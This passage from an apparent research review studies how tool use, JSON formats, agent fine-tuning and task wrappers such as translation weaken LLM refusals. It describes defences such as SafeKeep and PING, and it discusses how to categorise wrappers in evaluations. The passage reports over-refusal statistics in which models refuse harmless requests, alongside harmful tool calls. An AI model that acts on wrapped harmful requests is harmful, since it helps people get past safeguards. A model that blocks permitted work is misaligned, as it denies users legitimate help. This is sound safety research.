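To test whether the format causes unsafe behaviour, the researchers measured the average change in activations when they switched the specifications from plain text to JSON. They then subtracted this change from Llama's activations as it responded to harmful agent prompts. At a moderate strength, its refusal rate rose from 5.0% to 47.5% and its rate of harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of its outputs were unusable. This is good evidence that the format contributes to unsafe calls, although a comparison with a random change of the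 same size would have strengthened it.

The order in which they added the parts may exaggerate the role of the specifications. They added the instructions for using tools before the prompt described any tools, and such instructions may have little effect until there is a tool to use. When Rodríguez and colleagues added the tools first, the instruction to use them lowered Llama's refusals by another 45 points.

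Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to treat JSON specifications as a cue to act. If so, the format weakens the signal because training included many examples of acting on specifications and few of refusing them. The underlying cause would then be training coverage.

### Restoring the signal only partly restores refusals

Gupta and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in the five open models whose tool calls they had scored. In four, the refusal score was lower with tools than in chat. In all five, a lower score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

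They then repeated harmful requests with tools, but set each request's refusal score to its value in chat. If a weak refusal signal were the only cause of the unsafe calls, this change should have stopped most of them.

| Model | Score with tools | Unsafe calls that stopped | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Lower | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | Lower | 34% | 6% | 29% |
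| Qwen3-14B | Lower | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | Lower | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No clear change | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Only Gemma stopped making most of its unsafe calls, and it had made few to begin with. Llama's refusal score was the best predictor of unsafe calls (0.86), although adding tools hardly changed the score on average. A signal can therefore show which requests a model is likely to act on without explaining why the model refuses less with tools.

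In most cases where an unsafe call stopped, the model made no call at all. That is usually the right result for a harmful request, but pushing the models harder along the refusal direction stopped harmless calls too. In Qwen, the strongest push that still produced readable output cut the share of harmful requests with unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but also cut tool use for harmless requests from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, removing nearly all the unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones. A gentler push in Mistral lowered the unsafe rate from 27% to 17% without affecting harmless calls.

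The direction may also measure refusal poorly in some of these models. Removing it in chat should make a model refuse less, but it raised Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 94% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves ordinary answers mostly unchanged. Restoring a direction that measures refusal better might therefore stop more unsafe calls.

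The two studies' results are compatible. Pan and colleagues' intervention also left Llama 3.1 8B making harmful calls for 45% of requests. Their comparison is cleaner because they changed only the format of the specifications, while Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the request. Together, the studies suggest that the weaker signal is one cause of unsafe calls but not the only one.

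Yu and colleagues propose instead that an agent has separate pathways for language and actions, and that safety training governs only the language pathway. They inferred this from the models' outputs without examining their internals. In three of the models Gupta and colleagues studied, the refusal directions calculated with and without tools were similar, which suggests that tools weakened a shared signal. The two directions differed much more in Command R and Llama, so those models could still have something closer to separate pathways.

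### Is safe behaviour harder to generalize?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training may not fully solve the problem, because the safe way to do a task can change sharply when the task changes slightly. For example, if a drone has to avoid certain areas, moving its target by a metre may require a completely different route, whereas without that constraint it could fly almost straight to any target.

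They make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the right behaviour can change for a given change in the task. For a rule K that assigns a way of acting to each task Q, it is the largest value of

‖K(Q) − K(Q′)‖ / ‖Q − Q′‖

over all pairs of different tasks. A higher value generally makes a rule harder to learn from examples. Slutzky and colleagues studied a simple system whose next state is A times its current state plus B times the action, plus a disturbance. The unsafe rule performs best on average, while the safe one performs best under the worst possible disturbance. They proved that, under some conditions,

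Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe),

where R sets the cost of acting and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely A, B and R line up.

In the simplest case, with one dimension and B = R = 1, the multiplier is 1/(6|A|). If A is 0.1, the safe rule's constant is at least 1.67 times the unsafe rule's. If A is 0.2, the multiplier is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe rule is harder to learn. The proof doesn't apply in this case once A is above about 0.26. But in simulations, the safe rule had the higher constant even where the theorem gave no guarantee.

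The experiments support the argument beyond this simple system. Slutzky and colleagues trained a small network to fly a simulated drone by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher. On targets from training, the imitation error was below 1 with either kind of teacher. On new targets, it was 24.81 with the unsafe teacher, 144.69 with a safe teacher that avoided dangerous areas, and 194.16 with a safe teacher that coped with disturbances.

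They also trained Llama 3.2 1B to handle customer records by imitating GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. On familiar tasks the errors were similar, at 16.48 with the rules and 15.77 without. On new tasks they were 25.94 with the rules and 16.93 without.

These results concern doing permitted tasks safely rather than refusing harmful ones. Refusals may generalize more easily because they can be much the same for every task, whereas a safe route or a suitable warning depends on the task's details. Shayegani and colleagues' model, for example, learned to refuse requests about a subject it had not trained on. The argument therefore applies best to requests that an agent should carry out with limits.

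*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safe action often requires limiting how much an agent does, which all-or-nothing refusal cannot do. If a customer asks the bakery's assistant for one price and it emails the whole supplier list, a test that only distinguishes refusing from complying would count this as normal compliance. More refusal training would not fix that mistake, but it could help when the whole request is harmful, such as a request for the secret recipe.

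### Checking requests against plain-text tool descriptions

Pan and colleagues turned their finding about format into a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request with the tool specifications in plain text and classifies it as safe or unsafe to carry out. If the request is classified as safe, the agent continues with the usual JSON specifications. If it is classified as unsafe, the software blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short refusal, which the model completes. SafeKeep needs no retraining and works with commercial models, but it adds a step to every request.

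The researchers tested SafeKeep on 176 harmful requests from AgentHarm and 176 similar harmless ones. Four models refused an average of 23.8% of the harmful requests without a safeguard and 70.6% with SafeKeep. When the check used JSON specifications instead, they refused 45.0%.

The cost is harder to see, because Pan and colleagues report overall accuracy instead of results for harmless requests alone. With equal numbers of each kind, and if the correct response to a harmful request is always to refuse, then

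harmless requests handled correctly = 2 × accuracy − refusal rate.

The table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Model | Harmful refused: no check | JSON check | Plain-text check | Harmless handled correctly: no check | JSON check | Plain-text check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
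| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 94% | 57% | 87% |
| Average | 23.8% | 45.0% | 70.6% | 98% | 85% | 89% |

SafeKeep lowered the share of harmless requests handled correctly from about 98% to 89%. A developer might accept this drop for an agent that can send payments, but probably not for one that only looks up opening hours.

GPT-5.4 mini seems to be an exception, because it refused somewhat more harmful requests with the JSON check than with plain text. But with the JSON check it also failed on over 40% of the harmless requests, far more than with plain text, so it was worse at telling the two apart. The format of the specifications therefore mattered for all four models, though much less for Gemini than for Llama.

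### Repairing refusals after agent training

Developers often train a chat model further on examples of agent work, such as using websites. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. After it, Llama 3.1 8B completed 22.4% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4%. It also carried out 64.4% of harmful web tasks, up from 32.9%, and refused 6.9%, down from 26.0%.

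The study's five models, all from 2024, carried out more harmful tasks after training. Most also refused less, although Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on web tasks rose from 2.7% to 11.0%. The increase in harmful actions is partly due to improved skill, since a model that could barely use a website before training could do little harm there.

Like agent training, training on school mathematics problems can make models less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports this effect in two models, though it was smaller than the effect of training on harmful material. During training, the paper's method preserves the activation patterns linked to refusal, which kept the models safer while they still learned the mathematics.

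Refusals seem to depend heavily on how a response begins, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed for chat. In Hahm and colleagues' web test, every refusal by the original Llama began with "I cannot". In one example, the trained agent assigned 99.17% probability to the symbol that starts an action, leaving almost no chance of a refusal.

When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained agent to begin every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They therefore developed PING, which searches for an opening that makes the agent refuse only when it should. A language model proposes 100 openings over 20 rounds, and PING picks the one with the best combined score for refusing harmful tasks and accepting harmless ones. The openings typically state a commitment to help with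 safe tasks and decline harmful ones.

PING raised refusal rates by an average of 66.2 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, while reducing success on ordinary tasks by only 1.8%. Llama's refusal rate was 79.4% when the added text opened its response, but 14.3% when similar text came at the end of the user's prompt. Developers have to put the text in the prompt if a service doesn't let them start the model's response. This worked much better for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for Llama, with a refusal rate of 69.5% on coding tasks.

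The researchers also found that the trained agent's activations still registered harmful words in the request, but this signal had faded by the point where the response begins. PING restored the signal there. The training therefore seems to have left the agent able to recognize harm but weakened the effect of that recognition on its response. That would explain why a few words at the start of the response can bring refusals back, and it would make retraining less necessary than the drop in refusals suggests.

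### Does training on some wrappers help with others?

Users keep finding new tasks, so developers would always be behind if they had to teach refusals separately for each one. *Cross-Task Defense* suggests that refusals taught on one task partly carry over to others, although it tested only early Llama models on text tasks. After training on 500 refusals to summarize harmful documents, Llama 2 processed 38.0% of harmful documents in four other tasks, compared with 93.5% after training on only 10 refusals. The rate rose again to 46.3% with 2,000 refusals.

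Spreading 500 refusals over five tasks worked better for the hardest task, restoring capital letters, than devoting them all to it. Llama 2 still processed 75% of the documents when all the refusals were for that task, but only 30% when a fifth of them were. The model probably learned something from the other tasks that it could not learn from more practice at the same one.

After mixed training, Llama 2 still summarized 96% of harmless news articles, but the older Llama 1 summarized only 29%, compared with 82% when it was trained on summarization alone.

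In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of over-refusal. They put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of wrapper, so that models could not tell from the wrapper alone whether to refuse. They trained three open models to restate the underlying request, then respond as they would to that request without the wrapper. Chen and colleagues' small experiment with multiple-choice questions used harmless examples in the same way.

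One version of the method continues training with the harmful examples and unwrapped harmless requests. The other directly penalizes inconsistency. It gives each wrapped prompt a score s for how strongly the model leans towards refusing, and adds

(1/K) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

to the training loss, where s̄ is the average over K wrapped forms of the same request. This term is zero when the model treats all the forms alike. Another term pushes the average up for harmful requests and down for harmless ones, since a model that answered everything would also be consistent.

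Wu and colleagues then tested the models on 15 kinds of attack not in the training data. The average attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with the first version and to 12.4% with the second. The two versions differed more in over-refusal. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 25.7% to 56.0% with the first version but fell to 17.4% with the second. In the other two models, the second version increased over-refusal by 8 and 12 points, and Qwen and Llama lost about 5 points on a mathematics test.

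This shows that learning to refuse requests in some forms can help a model refuse them in new ones. But the new forms were known types of attack rather than ordinary tasks, and the models always answered in text. Shayegani and colleagues' results suggest that a new kind of output is a harder test, since the model's refusals in text did not carry over to requests to mark a picture.

None of these studies trains a model to refuse in translation, code and forms and then tests it on tool calls. Such an experiment would need harmless requests in every wrapper and a comparison model trained on the same number of refusals, all in chat. If both models refused tool calls equally often, the variety of wrappers would have added nothing. If the model trained on several wrappers did better, researchers could leave out one wrapper at a time from training to find which ones made the difference.

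## How wrapper categories should be defined

An experiment that leaves out one wrapper at a time needs a rule for what counts as one wrapper. Suppose the bakery's developer trains the assistant to refuse to translate the moonberry recipe into English, then asks it to translate the recipe into French, summarize it, and email it to a friend. Translating into French is hardly a new wrapper, emailing it clearly is, and summarizing it could count either way. A refusal to summarize would suggest that the training carries over to new tasks if the developer counts summarizing as a new wrapper, but it would be much weaker evidence if the developer counts it as more of the same.

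### Five ways to sort wrappers

Most studies sort wrappers by task name, such as translation or code completion. In Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues found that the internal direction separating mistaken refusals from ordinary answers varied between tasks, while refusals of plainly harmful requests shared one direction across tasks. Task names may therefore predict over-refusal better than they predict whether a justified refusal carries over.

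A single name can also cover very different requests. Chu and colleagues put polishing a text in the same group as translating it. Maskey and colleagues count translation, but not rephrasing, as benign, because a request to rephrase can be harmful in itself. They give the example of a request to make a call for violence more persuasive. A labeller who sees only the word "rewrite" can't tell whether the user wants to correct punctuation or make propaganda more effective.

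Wrapper categories can also be defined by who supplies the harmful content. In a translation the user supplies it, while in a story the model usually does. This definition comes closest to measuring what the user gains, but it is hard to apply when both contribute, such as when the user provides most of a program and the model writes the rest.

Sorting by output channel is easier, because a tester can usually read the channel from the prompt or the log, but wrappers that share a channel can have very different effects. Tools weakened refusals much less in Takehi and colleagues' tests, where the tools only examined a picture, than in Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, where the tools carried out the request. Model size may explain part of the difference.

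A tester can also sort wrappers by whether their format allows a refusal. This distinction explains some large effects, since most of the models Chen and colleagues tested stopped choosing harmful options once the list included a refusal. It is less useful for translations, stories and most code, which nearly always allow one.

The last way to define wrapper categories is to separate outputs that describe something from outputs that act. Cartagena and Teixeira scored a model's words and its tool calls separately, and the same run could pass on one and fail on the other. The robot tests also support this distinction, since models refused far more often when they gave a plan in text than when they moved the gripper. But writing a program for the robot, which is only text, lowered refusals almost as much as moving the gripper did.

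### What a good category must do

Wrapper categories should be defined so that two people labelling the same prompts usually agree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of agreement in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, for which two of them independently labelled 129 collections of prompts on six attributes. Agreement (kappa) was 0.862 for the form of the prompts, such as a single instruction or a conversation, but only 0.606 for the kind of thinking they called for, such as reasoning or creative writing. They labelled whole collections instead of single prompts, but people would probably also agree more about a wrapper's output channel than its purpose, because they can see the channel but have to infer the purpose.

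Fine categories are harder to apply than broad ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that plant instructions in material a model reads, compares its labels for 300 records with those that an author assigned separately. The two sets agreed on 97.7% of yes-or-no decisions about whether a record belonged to each of six broad classes. They gave the same classes to 87.3% of the records, about what independent errors would produce (0.977⁶ = 0.87). Only 56% of the records had identical labels for specific techniques.

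A category should also keep the underlying request fixed. Zhou and colleagues had a judge check whether their rewritten prompts kept the original intent, and 92–94% of the rewordings did, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions. A category of indirect questions would contain many prompts that ask for something else, and any change in the refusal rate would partly reflect those different requests. Story wrappers can also change the request. Some "stories about moonberry tart" need no recipe, so "stories in which a baker gives the amounts and oven time" is a better category.

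Wrappers in the same category should have similar effects, or their average describes none of them. Testers have to check this on several models. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, translating requests into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of unsafe answers from 7.6% to 13.5% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%.

One way to define the categories is to group wrappers by their results. *Olmo 3* did this with tests of ability. It put two tests in the same group if they ranked models in a similar order, then moved a few by hand so that every group had a single format. Similarly, a tester could group two wrappers together if the models that refuse most often in one also refuse most often in the other.

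Groups made this way fit the existing results well, but they don't include a rule for placing an untested wrapper. Predicting a new wrapper's effect is the hardest purpose for a category to serve. It is also the most useful, because users will keep inventing tasks and developers want to know in advance which ones are likely to weaken refusals.

### Testing one scheme

Chu and colleagues studied enough tasks for a rough test. They sorted nine tasks into three groups by how much the output relies on the user's text, which is close to sorting by who supplies the harmful content.

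| Group | Average harmful-response rates | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the user's text | Translation 0.512, summarization 0.400, polishing 0.319 | 0.410 |
| The user's text and the model's knowledge | Explanation 0.352, story writing 0.325, extension 0.268 | 0.315 |
| Mostly the model's knowledge | Dissemination 0.145, style writing 0.095, topic writing 0.071 | 0.104 |

If the groups are good, most of the variation between tasks should lie between groups instead of within them. Let xᵢ be the rate for task i, m the mean of all nine rates, and M the mean of the group containing that task. The share of the variance that the groups account for is

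share = Σ(M − m)² / Σ(xᵢ − m)²,

where both sums run over the nine tasks. The overall mean is 0.2763, and each group has three tasks, so the numerator is

3 × [(0.4103 − 0.2763)² + (0.3150 − 0.2763)² + (0.1037 − 0.2763)²] ≈ 0.148.

The denominator is 0.173, which gives a share of about 85%.

The grouping by Chu and colleagues does much better than chance. There are 280 ways to divide nine tasks into three groups of three, and the average grouping accounts for 25% of the variance. Only two account for more than theirs.

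But a simpler scheme, which only separates the three tasks that rely mostly on the model's knowledge from the other six, does almost as well and accounts for 78%. The first two groups also overlap, since explanation (0.352) has a higher rate than polishing (0.319).

The third group helps even less with prediction. Predicting each task's rate from the mean of the other tasks in its group gives an average error of 6.3 percentage points with three groups, 6.4 with two, and 13.2 with no grouping. This evidence supports separating tasks that rely mostly on the model's knowledge from the rest, but gives little reason to divide the rest further.

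Nine tasks from one study are also a small sample, and averaging over nine models hides how they differ. For Qwen3 alone, the three groups account for about 71% of the variance. Gemini 3 Pro's high rate for style writing doesn't fit the scheme.

The judge, the Moderation API, is a more serious problem because it tends to flag any output that copies the source texts closely. The groups may therefore predict how much flagged text remains in the output rather than how often the model refuses. The API's labels also matched human labels for only about 81% of sampled responses.

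Some tasks may be in the wrong group. Chu and colleagues had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the harmful responses followed the user's text. Explanation and translation both scored 4.94, though they are in different groups. Dissemination scored 4.65, far above the other two tasks in its group, which scored 3.02 and 3.19. Moving dissemination to the middle group would lower the share of variance from 85% to 74%. The scores cover only responses that the API flagged, so they don't prove the original placement wrong, but they show that two careful labellers could disagree about it.

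Chu and colleagues provide better evidence in a smaller experiment that kept the task the same. They gave six older models 94 hateful texts and asked for posts about a fictional character. One version of the prompt told the model to use only the supplied text, and the other also let it use its own knowledge. The rate of harmful responses was higher in the version with only the supplied text, by 8.5 percentage points for Gemma, 12.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23.4 for Vicuna and 31.9 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave no harmful responses in either version.

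People labelled these responses, so the API's errors can't explain the difference. Reliance on the user's text seems to matter, at least for some older models. But posts that draw only on a hateful text will probably repeat more of that text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models refused less or just copied more.

### Eight hard cases

Many real prompts fit more than one category. The table sorts eight of them under each scheme. It assumes the model can reply in ordinary text unless otherwise noted.

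| Case | Task name | Who supplies the harmful content | Output channel | Room to refuse | Describes or acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a text and email the result | Translation or email | User | Tool call | Yes | Acts |
| Write a story as JSON | Story or form | Model | Form fields | Only if a field takes free text | Describes |
| Choose an option that software then carries out | Multiple choice or tool use | User | Option letter | Only if the list includes a refusal | Acts |
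| Write the missing function in a user's program | Code completion | Both | Program code | Yes | Depends on whether software runs it |
| Translate a program into another programming language | Translation or coding | User | Program code | Yes | Depends on whether software runs it |
| Condense scattered notes into a plan | Summarization or planning | Both | Chat reply | Yes | Describes |
| Fetch a web page and summarize it | Summarization or tool use | Author of the page | Tool call, then chat reply | Yes | Both |
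| Write a program that moves a robot | Coding or robot control | Model | Program code | Yes | Acts once the program runs |

Task names work worst, since seven of the eight cases have two plausible labels. If one tester files the emailed translation under "translation" and another files it under "email", they could report different refusal rates for both categories, even with the same prompts and model.

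The other schemes are clearer but group unlike cases together. Sorting by output channel puts the translated program with the program that moves a robot, although the first gives the user a new version of something they already have and the second could injure someone. Sorting by supplier puts the translated program with the emailed translation, which reaches a new person as soon as the model makes the call.

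Some of the labels also depend on facts outside the prompt. The two requests for ordinary code count as actions only if software runs the code automatically. The story task leaves room for a refusal if its JSON includes a free-text field, or if the software accepts a reply that breaks the format. A labeller who sees only the prompt has to guess, so testers should record how the software handles the output.

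### Recording several attributes

Each row of the table has a different combination of entries in the last four columns, so those attributes together distinguish cases that any one of them would merge. *SoK* (2025), a separate survey of attacks on prompts and defences against them, likewise gives each attack every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations.

Recording attributes separately also shows which comparisons differ in only one attribute. A translation in chat and an emailed translation have the same supplier and the same room to refuse, but they differ in channel and in whether the output carries out an action. If the model refuses the emailed translation less often, either difference could be the cause. A tester could separate the two by having the model save the translation as a private draft through a tool call, which changes the channel without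 sending anything to anyone.

Existing attributes can also describe a new wrapper without adding a category. If the bakery adds text messaging, the developer can use them to describe "translate the card and text it to a friend" and look for earlier results with the same attributes. Other researchers can regroup the prompts later if a different scheme works better.

The main drawback is that the prompts have to cover more combinations. With four suppliers, five channels, two levels of room to refuse and two kinds of effect, there are 4 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 80 cells. Some can't occur, but a test of 1,000 prompts spread over all 80 would have about 12 in each. If a model refused all 12, its true failure rate in that cell could still be as high as 22%, using the usual 95% upper confidence limit.

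According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a tester needs 299 prompts without a single failure to rule out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence, and 2,995 to rule out a 0.1% rate. Ruling out a 1% rate in all 80 cells would take about 24,000 prompts.

Cartagena and Teixeira faced this problem because their design left only three runs for each combination of conditions. For their main comparisons, they pooled the runs for each model and system prompt, giving about 750 runs with harmful requests in each group. The pooled results are much more precise, but they average over six settings and seven kinds of request that may produce different results.

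A tester can avoid filling every cell by estimating the effect of each attribute across all the prompts. If P is the probability of refusal, a simple model is

log[P / (1 − P)] = b + supplier + channel + room + action,

where b is a baseline and each word stands for a number that depends on the prompt's label for that attribute. If half of the 1,000 prompts leave room to refuse, the estimate for that attribute rests on 500 prompts of each kind, not 12.

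This works only if each attribute has about the same effect whatever the others are, which is often untrue. In SG-Bench, Mou and colleagues recorded the task and the prompting method separately. Adding worked examples could make open-ended answers more harmful, but it helped most models choose the safer of two answers. The two tasks used different examples, which may explain part of the contrast, but a single estimate for "worked examples" would still have hidden both effects.

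The case for several attributes is still stronger, because recording a label takes little work compared with running more prompts. A tester can record every attribute, choose one or two comparisons in advance, and use most of the prompts for those. The remaining labels show what else varied.

### Holding out a category

Categories matter most when a developer wants to know whether refusals will carry over to wrappers missing from the training data. To find out, the developer trains on all categories but one, then tests on the one left out.

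The method comes from research on model ability. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups of tasks and trained a separate model for each group they held out. Some earlier work called a task unseen if its dataset was missing from training. Wei and colleagues counted a task as unseen only if training included no dataset from its group, and they also removed groups that overlapped with that group. For example, when they tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they also removed paraphrasing tasks from training. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) similarly holds out sentence completion because it may be too close to another held-out task.

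For refusals, the developer needs two other models for comparison. One has no refusals in any wrapper, and the other has refusals in all of them, including the held-out category. If the three models refuse wrapped requests in that category at rates R₀, R₁ and R, where R₁ is the rate for the model with the category held out, then

share carried over = (R₁ − R₀) / (R − R₀).

A value of 1 means the model refuses as often as if it had trained on the category, and 0 means the other wrappers didn't help. As before, all three models need harmless examples in each wrapper they train on, and the two trained on refusals need the same number of them.

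The choice of category can reverse the conclusion, because refusals can appear to generalize well when a subject is held out of training but not at all when a form of output is held out. When Shayegani and colleagues taught a model to give refusals in words to questions about pictures, its refusal rate for directly harmful requests to mark the picture fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. When they trained it on refusals in both forms, the rate was 96.5%, so the share carried over from words alone was (1.8 − 9.7) / (96.5 − 9.7), or about −9%. But refusals taught in both forms spread to questions about physical safety, a subject missing from the training.

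The size of the category matters too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train and test classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a model's internal activations. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When the test dataset was left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%.

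Fomin then held out whole categories. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with the whole category held out, while accuracy on each of the other categories fell by less than 4 points. The harmful category consisted of two very similar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, so holding out only one left the other in the training data. Fomin tested classifiers rather than models that refuse, but the same problem could easily arise with wrappers. If a developer holds out translation into French but trains on translation into Spanish, the test shows little about whether refusals carry over to a new kind of wrapper.

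When prompts have several labels, the developer has to remove every prompt that carries the held-out label. Holding out tool calls means removing requests to email a translation as well as requests to send a plain email. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar procedure for kinds of harm. To test whether an intervention based on one kind affects another, the researchers labelled each example with every kind that applied, dropped examples that had both labels, and checked the rest by hand. They ran the test only if at least 50 examples remained. Holding out a broad category may leave too few prompts for training, and the model could refuse badly for that reason alone.

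A developer can hold out a narrow category first and then a broader one that contains it. If the share of refusals carried over is 0.9 when French is held out and 0.2 when all translation is held out, refusals carry over well between languages but poorly from other tasks to translation. The best category to hold out is the one that most resembles what users will do next. For example, a bakery that plans to open in France should hold out a language, and one that plans to let its assistant send text messages should hold out every tool that sends anything.
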